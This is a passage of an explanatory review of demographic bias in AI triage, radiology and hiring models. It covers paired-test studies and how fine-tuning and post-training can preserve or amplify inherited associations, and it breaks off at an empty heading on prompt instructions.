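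Most studies of bias in triage use paired tests that change only the description of the patient. In one of the largest, Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations on triage, tests, treatment and mental-health assessment (Mount Sinai, *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, 2025). TechTarget reports that half of the cases were real and half synthetic, and that one of the 32 versions was a control with no social description.

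The models recommended advanced scans such as CT or MRI more often for patients described as high-income, and more often advised no further tests for those described as low-income. UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that models were also more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental-health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, even when these weren't clinically necessary. For some groups, according to Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025), models recommended mental-health assessments six to seven times more often than was clinically indicated.

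The income result is the easiest to interpret, because income doesn't affect whether a head injury needs a scan. The results on urgent care are harder to classify as favourable or unfavourable. Faster treatment may help patients, but unnecessary invasive procedures put them at risk, and an unwanted psychiatric assessment may lead staff to take a patient's physical symptoms less seriously.

Newer models are not necessarily better. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, repeated the test with GPT-5 on 500 cases and found no improvement over GPT-4o and worse results on several measures. A later study, *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI*, applied the method to OpenEvidence, a system that tens of thousands of American doctors use daily and that bases its answers on medical literature. OpenEvidence's recommendations on triage, tests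 and treatment were consistent across 20 patient descriptions, but its recommendations on mental-health screening differed sharply. One possible reason is that published guidelines specify how to treat a broken wrist more exactly than whom to screen for depression, so a model's associations have more influence on its screening recommendations.

### Combinations of race and sex

Lee and colleagues tested race and sex together. They started with 205 patients from a public sample of the Boston records, dropped those with too little information, and wrote 12 versions of each remaining case, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial groups. They gave the resulting 2,280 profiles to seven models.

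GPT-4o-mini assigned Native Hawaiian women an average level of 2.38 and White men 3.05. Lower numbers are more urgent, so the model rated the women about two thirds of a level more urgent than the men. This is the opposite of the disparities usually found in American health care. Most of the newer models in the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues also reversed the usual direction of disparity.

Lee and colleagues write that every model showed some significant bias, but their results show none for o3-mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash. Llama-3.1-70B showed a significant effect of race, but its averages for the 12 groups ranged only from 2.46 to 2.52, a difference that would rarely change a patient's place in the queue.

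The 2,280 profiles came from only 190 patients, with 12 profiles each, all from one hospital, so a handful of unusual cases could have a large influence on the averages. The tests used plain prompts or prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. They didn't cover the most accurate method, which was to add similar past cases. Those cases could introduce biases from the nurses' earlier decisions.

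The absence of bias in o3-mini does not justify using it for triage. With a plain prompt, it under-triaged 43.4% of the 1,000 patients in the accuracy test, more than any other method Lee and colleagues tried on those records. The absence of bias also does not carry over to other medical uses. Scimex's *New AI models still reproduce racial and gender stereotypes in medicine* reports that, when asked to write example cases of various diseases, o3-mini overrepresented Black patients in conditions stereotypically associated with them. Its median error was 44%, compared with 15% for the older GPT-4.

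### Telling bias from instability

In a much larger test of sex alone, Young and Matthews swapped the patient's sex in 9,346 cases, changed the first name to match, and counted how often the assigned level changed. They had decided in advance to treat a change rate above 5% as more than random variation, and all five models exceeded it.

That threshold was too low for some models. In another part of the study, the researchers removed the name, age and sex from both versions of each case and made the pronouns neutral. This should have made the two texts in each pair identical, so any remaining changes were random. In the table, a ratio above 1 means the woman's version more often got the less urgent level.

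| Model | Level changed after swapping sex and name | Level changed with name, age and sex removed | Ratio of changes against women to changes against men, after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

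For DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron, swapping the patient's sex changed the triage level no more often than asking twice about the same anonymous patient did. The comparison isn't exact, because removing the age may have made some cases harder to judge and the answers less stable. But the number of changes is no evidence that these three models respond to sex. Nemotron's answers are too unstable for triage of any patient.

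The direction of the changes is more informative than their rate. Random changes should go against women and men equally often, as DeepSeek's did when the cases were anonymous. After the swap, about 765 of its changes gave the woman the less urgent level and about 355 gave it to the man, a difference of 4.4% of all pairs. Replacing a name with another of the same sex and race changed 9.9% of DeepSeek's answers, with no clear direction, while changing only the stated sex produced 1.57 changes against women for every one against men. DeepSeek was therefore both unstable and biased against women in this test, and a tester who looked only at the 12% of pairs that changed would have misjudged the size of both problems.

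Gemini's results are harder to break down. Swapping a name for another of the same sex altered 18.5% of its answers, more than the 11.7% altered by swapping both name and sex. However, the researchers ran the name test through a different online service from the main test, so some of those changes may have come from the service rather than the name.

### When a difference is clinically justified

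The usual objection to paired tests in medicine is that a patient's sex, age or ancestry can be evidence about what is wrong. Severe abdominal pain in a 25-year-old woman, unlike in a man of the same age, might be a sign of ectopic pregnancy, which can cause fatal bleeding. A model that gave both patients the same triage level might be failing to account for that risk.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge this. They assumed that the level shouldn't depend on race or sex because the triage guidelines contain no separate rules for different groups. This assumption is a reasonable starting point, but guidelines also expect staff to use judgment. Young and Matthews excluded obstetric cases and 22 others linked to one sex, such as ovarian and testicular complaints. This removed the obvious cases but left in others, such as a young woman whose record says only "abdominal pain".

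Differences in how common a disease is among men and women can't justify every difference in triage. When the patient's sex was swapped, DeepSeek gave the woman's version the less urgent level in 91 chest-pain cases and the man's in 10. Heart disease is more common in men, at least before old age, but the triage level should also reflect what happens if the guess is wrong. Young and Matthews cite research in which women under 50 who went to hospital with a heart attack were more than twice as likely to die there as men of the same age. Women with heart attacks also already wait longer for assessment, and a lower rate of heart disease is a weak reason to extend that wait.

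Race is usually a weaker clinical reason than sex for treating patients differently. It is a rough guide to ancestry, which matters for a few conditions such as sickle-cell disease, and a record of the condition itself would be far more useful. A doctor may reasonably admit a homeless patient with pneumonia because the patient has nowhere warm to recover, but homelessness doesn't justify a psychiatric assessment for someone with a sprained ankle.

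Before a model is tested, clinicians can mark which cases should have different answers depending on a patient attribute such as sex, and in which direction. Testers can then tell justified differences from unjustified ones. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of Chinese language models, used 19 cases chosen because the complaints had little or no connection to patients' social characteristics. A consistent difference in such cases counts as a fault. The test should also include cases where the answer ought to change, since a model that always ignores sex will be wrong for some patients.

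Testers can also add a relevant medical fact that the records leave out and see whether the model's ratings change. In an invented example, a tester has 200 cases of abdominal pain in young adults, each written once about a woman and once about a man. The model rates the woman's version as more urgent in 30 pairs and the man's in 6. The tester then adds a negative pregnancy test to the women's records. If the split changes to 8 and 7, the model was probably responding to the possibility of pregnancy, as a good nurse would. If it stays near 30 and 6, the model is responding to some other association.

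Outcomes can also help show whether sex is useful evidence. If it is, including it should improve the model's predictions of who turns out to be seriously ill. When Young and Matthews removed name, age and sex, Gemini's agreement with the nurses fell only from 0.598 to 0.584, which suggests that none of the three helped it much. Agreement with the nurses isn't an ideal measure, because they knew the patient's sex and may have been biased themselves.

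Past triage decisions can't show whether a difference is justified, for the same reason. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) trained a model to imitate the decisions staff recorded at a French hospital, then swapped the patients' sex. The model's answers changed in a consistent direction, which suggests a pattern in the records. The researchers caution that conclusions about bedside care would first require either a reassessment by clinicians who don't know the patients' sex or a comparison with outcomes.

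Young and Matthews compared DeepSeek's triage levels with hospital admissions. Among patients given the same level, the proportions of women and men admitted differed by no more than 1.3 percentage points. A level 3 therefore meant about the same chance of admission for both sexes, a property called calibration. The result of the paired test still stands, because a model can be calibrated overall and still give individual women a less urgent level than otherwise identical men. Testers should calculate calibration from the original patients only, because an altered copy has the same outcome as its original and would make the two sexes look more alike.

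### Diagnosis from chest X-rays

A tester can't change a patient's race on an X-ray as easily as in a written case. Studies of medical images therefore compare error rates between groups of real patients, using expert diagnoses as the reference.

In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested CheXzero, a model trained on chest X-rays and radiologists' reports about them, much as CLIP was trained on photographs and captions. On 666 images, it was about as accurate as three radiologists at detecting an enlarged central chest, fluid around the lungs and cloudy areas in the lungs. But the share of cases it missed varied more between demographic groups than the share the radiologists missed, with an especially large gap between White men and Black women.

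The paper reports p-values as low as 10⁻²⁰⁶ for these comparisons, far smaller than 666 images could produce. Such values can arise when researchers repeatedly resample the same images and treat the resamples as independent evidence, a mistake like the one Yadav identified with pairs of biographies. The sizes of the gaps are more useful than the p-values, and a collection of 357,167 images from Boston supports the general finding. On those images, the model was more likely to call an ill patient healthy if the patient was female, Black or aged 18 to 40. It made this error about 20 percentage points more often for women aged 18 to 40 than for women over 80.

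The model misclassified ill patients as healthy more often in some groups than in others, and in those groups it misclassified healthy patients as ill less often. This suggests that its disease scores were lower for those groups, so using the same cut-off for everyone missed more of their disease. Young patients are usually healthy, so a model may learn to associate the look of a young chest with a normal report. That association improves its predictions on average, but it can lead the model to miss pneumonia in a young patient.

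The researchers also checked whether the model's embeddings contained demographic information. They froze the model, trained a simple classifier on its embeddings, and tested the classifier on 480 images balanced by age, sex and race. Given one Black patient and one patient from another group, the classifier would pick out the Black patient about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Three radiologists with more than ten years' experience did barely better than chance at identifying race from the same images. A radiologist reviewing the model's work may therefore be unable to see the feature that led to an error.

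Because this information is present, removing race from the patient's file won't hide it from the model. Its presence doesn't prove that the model uses it in diagnosis. In Chen and Xiao's study, the models that inferred applicants' backgrounds hardly changed their scores.

An earlier study, *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023), found a similar problem in classifiers built on a frozen model. Glocker, Jones and colleagues trained three such classifiers on about 76,000 X-rays and tested them on about 38,000 others. They performed 10.7 to 11.6% worse at detecting fluid around the lungs in Black patients than on average across groups. A conventional network trained directly on the same X-rays had smaller gaps between groups and was more accurate overall.

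### Radiology cases given to chat models

In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 published quiz cases. They described each patient in writing with one of eight combinations of race and sex, then asked for the most likely diagnosis. The models received either a written description of the scans or the scans themselves. GPT-5 was right in about 81% of cases with the descriptions but only about 50% with the scans. The other two models' accuracy fell from about 55% to about 26%.

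The paper concludes that the models showed racial and sex biases, but its evidence is weak. Of 216 comparisons between racial groups, 10 were statistically significant, as were 4 of 72 between the sexes. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 11 and 4 significant results, respectively. The researchers didn't correct for the number of comparisons, and they acknowledge that the study may overestimate bias and that some differences could reflect real variation in disease prevalence. The results are compatible with small biases in particular situations but don't establish any.

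None of the significant differences occurred when the prompt asked the model to think step by step, and the paper suggests that such prompts may reduce bias. Lee and colleagues also found smaller gaps with step-by-step prompts. But in Young and Matthews's study, the same kind of instruction reduced agreement with nurses for all five models and made answers less stable for four. With that instruction, Gemini put 93% of patients in level 1. The software that extracts the level from a longer answer could have caused such an extreme shift, for example by picking up the "1" from the first step. Reading a few dozen answers would show whether it did. A hospital shouldn't assume that a prompt that helped with one model and task will help with another.

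### Evidence from actual use

There is very little evidence from patients whom staff triaged with the help of a language model. All the emergency studies described above, including those of products already in use, relied on past records or written cases. They can't show whether a nurse would have caught the model's mistakes or changed a correct decision because of the model's answer.

In *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026) searched for studies of automated triage with real patients outside hospitals, such as online symptom checkers. Four studies, published between 2018 and 2024, met their criteria. All four tested systems that followed fixed rules, and none tested machine learning or a chat model. Under-triage ranged from 2% to 17.2%, though the studies defined it differently. None compared accuracy between demographic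 groups, even though three had recorded patients' age and sex.

A hospital can start testing a model with a silent trial, in which the model rates each patient's urgency on arrival but staff don't see the rating. The hospital then compares the ratings with what happened to the patients and counts the urgent cases the model missed in each group. Such a trial puts nobody at risk from the model's advice, but it needs a lot of patients. If the model misses 10% of urgent patients in one group and 15% in another, the hospital needs about 680 urgent patients from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

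In the Boston records that Young and Matthews used, 5.9% of visits were level 1 and 7.8% involved Hispanic patients. If Hispanic patients are as likely as others to be in level 1, finding 680 Hispanic level 1 patients would take about 148,000 visits. Combining levels 1 and 2 reduces this to about 22,000, but level 2 patients would then outnumber level 1 patients by more than five to one, which could hide a problem at level 1. Hospitals that want to check level 1 separately will probably have to pool their results.

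## Why fine-tuning can leave inherited associations in place

An employer or hospital that finds a gap between groups may try to remove it by fine-tuning the model on its own carefully chosen records. Sometimes this works, but sometimes the association survives even though nothing in the new records supports it. Bias transfer occurs when a source model's bias persists after someone adapts the model to a new task.

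### How a weight survives training

*When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) explains the basic mechanism with a one-layer model. The model turns *z*, the weighted sum of an example's features, into a probability with the logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)). A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, and larger sums give probabilities closer to 1.

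Let *w* stand for the weights, *x* for the features and *y* for the correct answer, which is 1 or 0. The penalty is the same negative logarithm as in pretraining, and differentiating it with respect to the weights gives the gradient for one example:

(σ(*w*·*x*) − *y*)*x*

The part in brackets is the model's error, a single number. At each step, training subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights. Each weight therefore changes in proportion to its feature, and a weight whose feature is 0 doesn't change.

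Suppose a model for screening résumés has two features, a relevant qualification and a mention of rugby, with weights of 1 and 2. A company fine-tunes it on its own records, none of which mention rugby. One record is of an applicant with the qualification whom the company rejected, so *x* is (1, 0) and *y* is 0. The model gives this applicant a probability of σ(1), or 0.73, so the gradient is (0.73, 0). With a step size of 0.5, the weights change from (1, 2) to (0.63, 2). Thousands of further records may change the first weight a lot, but the second stays at 2.

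The company then uses the model on new applicants. An applicant whose résumé mentions neither the qualification nor rugby has a total of 0 and a probability of 0.50. Adding rugby to the same résumé raises the total to 2 and the probability to 0.88. Testing the model on records the company had set aside would not have revealed this effect, because those records don't mention rugby either.

The same argument applies to combinations of features. Training can change the weights only in directions that occur in the new examples. If an embedding has 768 numbers and the company has 500 examples, training leaves the weights unchanged in at least 268 independent directions.

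Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, but it works slowly. With a learning rate of 0.05 and a decay of 0.0005, a thousand steps would reduce the rugby weight only from 2 to about 1.95.

Adding the right examples works much faster. Suppose the company adds résumés that mention rugby but lack the qualification, and half of them led to an interview. The model gives each a 0.88 probability of an interview, so it overestimates by 0.38 on average. Training lowers the rugby weight until it reaches 0, where the average error is also 0.

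Real networks have many layers, and training them on one kind of example can change how they respond to other kinds. The one-layer argument therefore shows how an association can persist, but not that it always will.

An association can also persist when a developer freezes the network and trains a new last layer, because the new layer's inputs are features that the old network computes. If the old network produces the same feature for rugby as for leadership experience, the new layer can't raise the score for leadership experience without also raising it for rugby.

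### Squares, dogs and faces

Salman and colleagues tested this on ResNet-18, a small image-recognition network. They added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a collection that developers often use for pretraining, and trained the network on the altered collection. They then adapted it to other image tasks whose training pictures contained no squares, added the square to test pictures, and counted how many correct answers became wrong.

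When the team trained only the last layer, the model stayed sensitive to the square across the new tasks. Training all the weights reduced this sensitivity but didn't eliminate it. When the team trained all the weights in other network designs, those designs were less affected than ResNet-18. The number of marked pictures in the source data didn't clearly affect how much of the sensitivity remained.

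The team also put the square on random pictures in the new training data, so that its presence was unrelated to the right answer. This removed the effect when they trained all the weights, but did not fully remove it when they trained only the last layer.

Another experiment used a naturally occurring cue. In the source data, dogs often appeared with people and cats never did, so the model treated a person as evidence that the animal was a dog. The team then adapted the model using 485 new pictures each of cats and dogs, none with people in them. Whether they trained only the last layer or the whole network, the model's predictions remained highly sensitive to the presence of a person.

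In an experiment on age and gender, the source data contained 4,000 young women, 1,000 old women, 1,000 young men and 4,000 old men, so a model could be right 80% of the time by labelling every woman "young" and every man "old". The team then adapted the model on 10,000 other faces, with each sex split equally between young and old. Men made up none of these faces in one version, 20% in another and 50% in the third. In every version, and with both training methods, the model was more sensitive to gender than one first trained on balanced source data.

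Missing features can't explain the result with equal numbers of men and women. One possible reason is that the source model had already learned to judge age. It would have been right about many of the new faces from the start, so the errors and gradients for those faces would have been small. The features that indicate gender may also overlap with those that indicate age, which would make them harder to discard than a yellow square.

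The last experiment tested a naturally occurring bias instead of a planted one. ImageNet has a category for chain-link fences, and models trained on it respond strongly to fence patterns. The team adapted such a model to CIFAR-10, whose 50,000 training pictures show ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and then laid a fence pattern over the test pictures. The model's answers shifted heavily towards particular categories, even when the team had trained all its weights on CIFAR-10. A model trained only on CIFAR-10 was unaffected. Fine-tuning had therefore left the fence response in place, although it was irrelevant to the new task.

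### A thin layer over an unchanged ability

Fine-tuning can also hide an ability without removing it. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model to count letters in a string, nearly always the letter *a*. They then fine-tuned it to count *b*, using strings that contained exactly one more *b* than *a*. The model could get the right answer by counting *a* as before and adding one.

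Several tests suggested that the model kept its ability to count *a*'s after it was fine-tuned to count *b*'s. A simple classifier could still read the number of *a*'s from the model's internal activity. Deleting between 5 and 15 neurons restored the ability to count *a*'s and damaged the ability to count *b*'s. Retraining the model to count *a*'s took about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a model that had first learned to count *b*'s. The paper calls the small part that fine-tuning added a "wrapper".

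The team found a similar effect in models that write short children's stories. They pretrained a model on stories that included plot twists, then fine-tuned it to avoid twists. In one version, only 12% of its stories still had a twist, the same share as for a control model pretrained without twists. The team then trained both models on stories with twists. After 30 steps, the share had risen to 56% for the model pretrained with twists and 31% for the control. After 300 steps, the shares were 69% and 44%.

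If social associations behave the same way, a developer's post-training could stop a model from expressing one, and an employer's later fine-tuning on an unrelated task could lead the model to express it again. Jain and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can accidentally undo safety training in this way. However, they did not test social bias, and fine-tuning at higher learning rates sometimes changed the underlying computation.

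### The old shortcut beside the new skill

A fine-tuned model can perform well on new data and still rely on its old shortcut whenever it is available. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 pictures, 60% of which contained a small box whose position indicated the picture's class. They then fine-tuned it on 2,500 pictures without boxes. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning at a moderate learning rate with a method they designed to stop the model from relying on the shortcut.

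| Test pictures | Ordinary fine-tuning | The team's method |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in the position that matches the picture | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Box kept, picture replaced with another | 83.4% | 8.75% |

The last row shows the percentage of answers that matched the box instead of the picture. Guessing would give about 10%. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model recognised most pictures without a box, so a test on clean pictures would have suggested that the shortcut was gone. But when a box was present, the model mostly ignored the picture.

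The team could also move in a straight line from the old weights to the new ones without a sharp loss of accuracy on pictures with boxes. Their method pushes the weights out of that region and trains the model to represent pictures the same way with or without the box. It needs examples of both kinds, so someone must already know what the shortcut is. The method was less successful on a harder task with 100 categories, where accuracy was 42.7% without a box and 36.4% with one in a random position.

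Ordinary fine-tuning did break the shortcut in two situations. One was when the learning rate was high, which is also likely to destroy much of the useful knowledge from pretraining. The other was when every picture in the original data contained a box, so the model had learned nothing else it could reuse.

### Evidence that the new data matter more

Other experiments suggest that a fine-tuned model's bias comes mainly from the fine-tuning data. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa for two tasks. The first was to identify people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed, and the second was to detect toxic comments among nearly 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages.

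Before fine-tuning a model to identify people's occupations, researchers added random noise to its embeddings, applied a method that removes gender from them, or skipped pretraining altogether. These changes greatly altered the bias measured before fine-tuning, but hardly affected the gaps between men and women in how often the fine-tuned model identified their occupations correctly. For example, it was 1.3 times as likely to identify a male surgeon correctly as a female one, however strongly the researchers had applied the gender-removal method.

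The share of women in each occupation's biographies predicted these gaps much better than the original model's bias did. A 10% increase in that share went with a 6.5% increase in the ratio of women's to men's accuracy. A reduction in the original model's bias as large as the one the gender-removal method achieved for nurses went with a change of only 0.5% in the ratio. For toxic comments, the model's earlier associations had a larger effect, but the fine-tuning data still mattered more.

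When Steed and colleagues balanced the data so that each occupation had equal numbers of men and women, the gaps barely changed. Balancing does not change how people write about male and female surgeons, and a pretrained model can pick up the difference from other words.

The toxicity task gave clear evidence of inheritance. After the team removed every comment that mentioned terms such as "gay" from the fine-tuning data, the pretrained model still made almost the same pattern of errors across those terms. It labelled a comment consisting only of the word "gay" as toxic. A model without pretraining lost the pattern when trained on the same reduced data. As with rugby in the résumé example, removing a feature from the new data kept fine-tuning from changing the old association.

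Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, had more success with changing the data. They pretrained an image model to recognise gender, then fine-tuned all its weights on 1,024 pictures to recognise one of 11 other facial attributes. For seven attributes, the fine-tuned model was no more biased than when they started from models pretrained on less gendered tasks. For the other four, including earrings and bags under the eyes, it was more biased.

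Inheritance was more likely when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the new data, when it was harder to see than gender, and when there were few new pictures. The choice of starting model stopped mattering at around 512 pictures for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

The researchers then tried to correct the bias in a model pretrained with MoCo, a widely used method. When women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes in the fine-tuning data, the model wrongly reported bags 46 percentage points more often for men than for women. Raising women's share to 30% cut the gap to 27 points without reducing accuracy. At 40% the gap was only 5 points, but the model ranked a face with bags above one without 85% of the time, down from 88%.

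Giving the existing pictures of women more weight in training, without collecting more, reduced the gap from 45 points to 34 and then 17 for the same two changes in women's share.

Fine-tuning data could also make up for gaps in the pretraining data. One test measured how well models recognised household objects from around the world after fine-tuning on 128 pictures. When 10% of those pictures came from a geographically varied collection, a model pretrained on ImageNet was right 8.4% of the time and one pretrained on more varied pictures was right 13.1% of the time. Doubling the share to 20%, which added about 13 pictures from that collection, raised the ImageNet model's score to 21.7%.

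### Reconciling the results

Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman's team found more persistent bias because they froze most of the network. That explains part of the difference, but the link between gender and age also survived when Salman's team trained all the weights. The content of the new data also mattered, as the table shows.

| Association | Weights trained | New data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
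| Yellow square (Salman and colleagues) | Last layer | No squares | Persisted |
| Yellow square | Last layer | Squares on random pictures | Partly persisted |
| Yellow square | All | No squares | Persisted, but weaker |
| Yellow square | All | Squares on random pictures | Removed |
| Gender and age (Salman and colleagues) | Last layer or all | Equal numbers of young and old for each sex | Persisted |
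| Position of a box (Lubana and colleagues) | All | No boxes | Persisted except at high learning rates |
| Identity terms and toxicity (Steed and colleagues) | All | Identity terms removed | Persisted |
| Gender and bags under the eyes (Wang and Russakovsky) | All | More women with bags | Mostly removed |

Fine-tuning most often removed an association when it could change the whole network and the new data contained examples that contradicted the association. Leaving the feature out of the new data was not enough. A company worried that a model favours rugby players should therefore include examples of rugby players with both good and bad outcomes, instead of deleting every mention of the sport.

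In the experiment on bags under the eyes, the fine-tuning data was itself correlated with gender, so adding women reduced bias from both the pretrained model and the new data. The correction narrowed the gap, but the result doesn't show how much of the inherited association it removed.

The gaps Steed's team found in identifying occupations are also compatible with inheritance. The biographies used for fine-tuning contained much the same stereotypes as the pretraining text. A model could learn them from either source, so removing one made little difference. In the dog and fence experiments, the fine-tuning data did not contain the correlation, so it could only have come from the pretrained model.

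### Bias in the model and bias in its use

Some of the dispute is about whether intrinsic bias, measured in the model itself, predicts extrinsic bias, measured in its decisions, as one might expect if inherited bias matters. Steed and colleagues found moderate correlations between the two, 0.43 across occupations and 0.59 across identity terms, but bias in the fine-tuning data explained most of them. They also cite earlier work by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues that found no reliable relationship in an older kind of word embedding.

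More recent work on CLIP, the model that matches images to captions, reached a similar result. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) took ten versions of CLIP with similar accuracy but different levels of bias and connected each to the same language model to answer questions about pictures and write captions. They trained only a small connector between the two models and kept both frozen. They then made 28 comparisons of bias before and after the models were connected, using several measures of gender, skin-tone and ethnicity bias, and found no significant correlation.

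With only ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant, and the strongest in the study was 0.61. The study could therefore easily have missed a moderate relationship.

The bias measured in CLIP also depended on the pictures used. The version with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest gender bias on pictures of guitars. A score from one set of pictures may therefore be a poor guide to the same model's bias in another use.

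The team's explanation is that training the connectors made the ten systems more alike. The average similarity between their internal representations rose from 0.940 to 0.994. This could explain why differences in bias between the versions disappeared, but it doesn't show that the systems were unbiased. If all ten versions already associated nurses with women, every finished system could inherit that association and the correlation could still be zero.

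Researchers can use a correlation across models to test whether choosing a less biased model leads to a less biased result. To test whether an association survived fine-tuning, they need to compare the system with one that never had it, as Salman's team did. Both results matter when choosing a model, but neither can replace testing the finished system on its actual task.

Unlike fine-tuning, prompting leaves the weights unchanged, and *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found much stronger correlations between a model's bias before and after prompting than those reported for fine-tuning.

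### Tests on current language models

Most of the fine-tuning experiments used image classifiers or language models that are small by today's standards. For chat models, researchers have recently compared base models with the versions developers release after post-training.

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* examined the internal activity of three such pairs of models, from the OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families. The researchers compared sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" with the same sentence using "diligent", and measured how much more probability a model assigned to the stereotyped version. Adding noise to the model's representation of the subject, here "Italy", weakened this preference. Restoring the original activity at one point in the network brought some of the preference back, and the amount restored showed how much that point contributed.

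Next, they restored the activity using values from the other model in the pair. The base model's values worked about as well in the post-trained model as that model's own values did, and vice versa. Post-training had therefore left the two models' representations of the stereotypes nearly interchangeable.

The strength of the preferences changed modestly and in no consistent direction. For stereotypes about professions, it rose by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5 but fell by 8.9% in Llama 3.2. The traced models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, were far smaller than the models companies are likely to use for important decisions. Preferring one sentence to another is also quite different from choosing a job applicant.

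The paper concludes that developers need to address bias during pretraining, but its experiments suggest that this may be difficult. For example, removing Reddit text brought gender scores closer to neutral on two tests but moved race scores in opposite directions on the same tests.

*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) followed models through post-training and found that they became more likely to assume a person was a woman, whatever the occupation, but the differences between occupations persisted. As an invented example, suppose a base model writes about a woman in 90% of stories about nurses and 20% of stories about engineers. If post-training tripled the odds of a woman in both cases, the figures would become about 96% and 43%. The model would write about many more female engineers but would still associate nursing with women.

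The shift is hard to explain as the model copying the balance of men and women in its post-training data. The researchers found only 7.7% more female than male words in the examples used for supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, and considered this difference too small to cause the shift.

### Why some gaps reversed

Gao and colleagues suggest that the reversed gaps in their hiring audit arose because post-training first pushed models past equality, and that later methods moved some back towards it. They did not compare each model with its own base version to test this.

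Wang, Shen and Thaler made that comparison for ten pairs of models in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (2026). They generated candidate profiles for 177 occupations and stated each candidate's demographic group. The table converts the changes they report into differences in how often the models selected otherwise identical candidates.

| Comparison | Base models | Post-trained models |
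|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | 2.6% more often | 13.5% more often |
| Black compared with White candidates | 1.9% more often | 10% more often |
| Disabled compared with non-disabled candidates | 3.4% less often | 8.4% less often |

These results support part of the explanation. Post-training didn't teach the models to disregard identity, and the effects of sex, race and disability all grew. But the base models already leaned slightly towards women and Black candidates, so in this test post-training enlarged existing gaps instead of reversing them.

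Much of the enlargement could simply come from models learning to use all the information in a profile, identity included. The base models hardly responded to anything in the profiles, including qualifications, and a model that chooses almost at random can't discriminate much. In the same ten pairs, post-training multiplied the weight on different qualifications by about 3.4 to 4.5. The effects of sex and race grew about fivefold. The effect of disability grew only about two and a half times, so the penalty for disability shrank relative to qualifications.

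Wang and colleagues also looked for a cause in the post-training data of Olmo 3, the only family they tested whose data is fully open. Among examples meant to teach safe behaviour, those supporting equal treatment for disabled people were 34% less common than those for women or other gender groups and 40% less common than those about race. In the 32-billion-parameter model, post-training shifted the internal representations of gender and race towards hiring more than it shifted that of disability. This fits the idea that models learned to favour groups with more of these supportive examples. But the comparison covers only three groups, and many other differences between them could explain the pattern. A direct test would be to add examples about disability, repeat the training and check whether the penalty shrinks.

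Changes in how models treat older applicants are harder to explain by lessons about equality. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten other pairs of base and post-trained models by having them choose between two applicants for jobs in 76 occupations. The post-trained models were 3.6% less likely than the base models to choose applicants over 45, and this shift appeared in eight of the ten pairs. In the Olmo models, it arose during supervised fine-tuning, the stage that also most improved how well they chose applicants whose skills and experience fitted the job.

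That timing again suggests that models may pick up more irrelevant details as they learn to read applications. The test itself could also contribute, because Bone and colleagues signalled age by changing the graduation date and left the applicant's skills and job history the same. A model may have given a lower score because the work history seemed sparse for someone who had graduated 25 years earlier.

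Differences between generations of models have other possible causes. GPT-3.5-turbo and its successors differ in pretraining data and size as well as post-training. Models may also respond differently when a prompt looks like a fairness test, especially if a profile states the candidate's race. Vohra and Ravikiran found no racial gap in the recent models they audited, so some newer models may really have become less sensitive to identity.

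To separate these explanations, researchers can give the same paired applications to a model after each stage of its training and compare how many decisions change with the name and how many change with a qualification. If the name matters less and less compared with the qualification, training is reducing the model's sensitivity to identity. A shrinking average gap would not show this, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out, as they did for GPT-oss-120b. The comparison requires access to the intermediate versions of the model, which few developers release. An employer using a closed model can test only the finished product, and should repeat the test after every update or round of fine-tuning.

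## Other ways to correct a model before use

Besides fine-tuning the model on better examples, an employer that finds a gap between groups can add instructions to the prompt, remove details that reveal who an applicant is, edit the numbers inside the model as it runs, or train it to drop particular stereotypes. The first two require only a way to send text to the model, for example through a vendor's interface, while the last two require access to its weights.

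### Instructions

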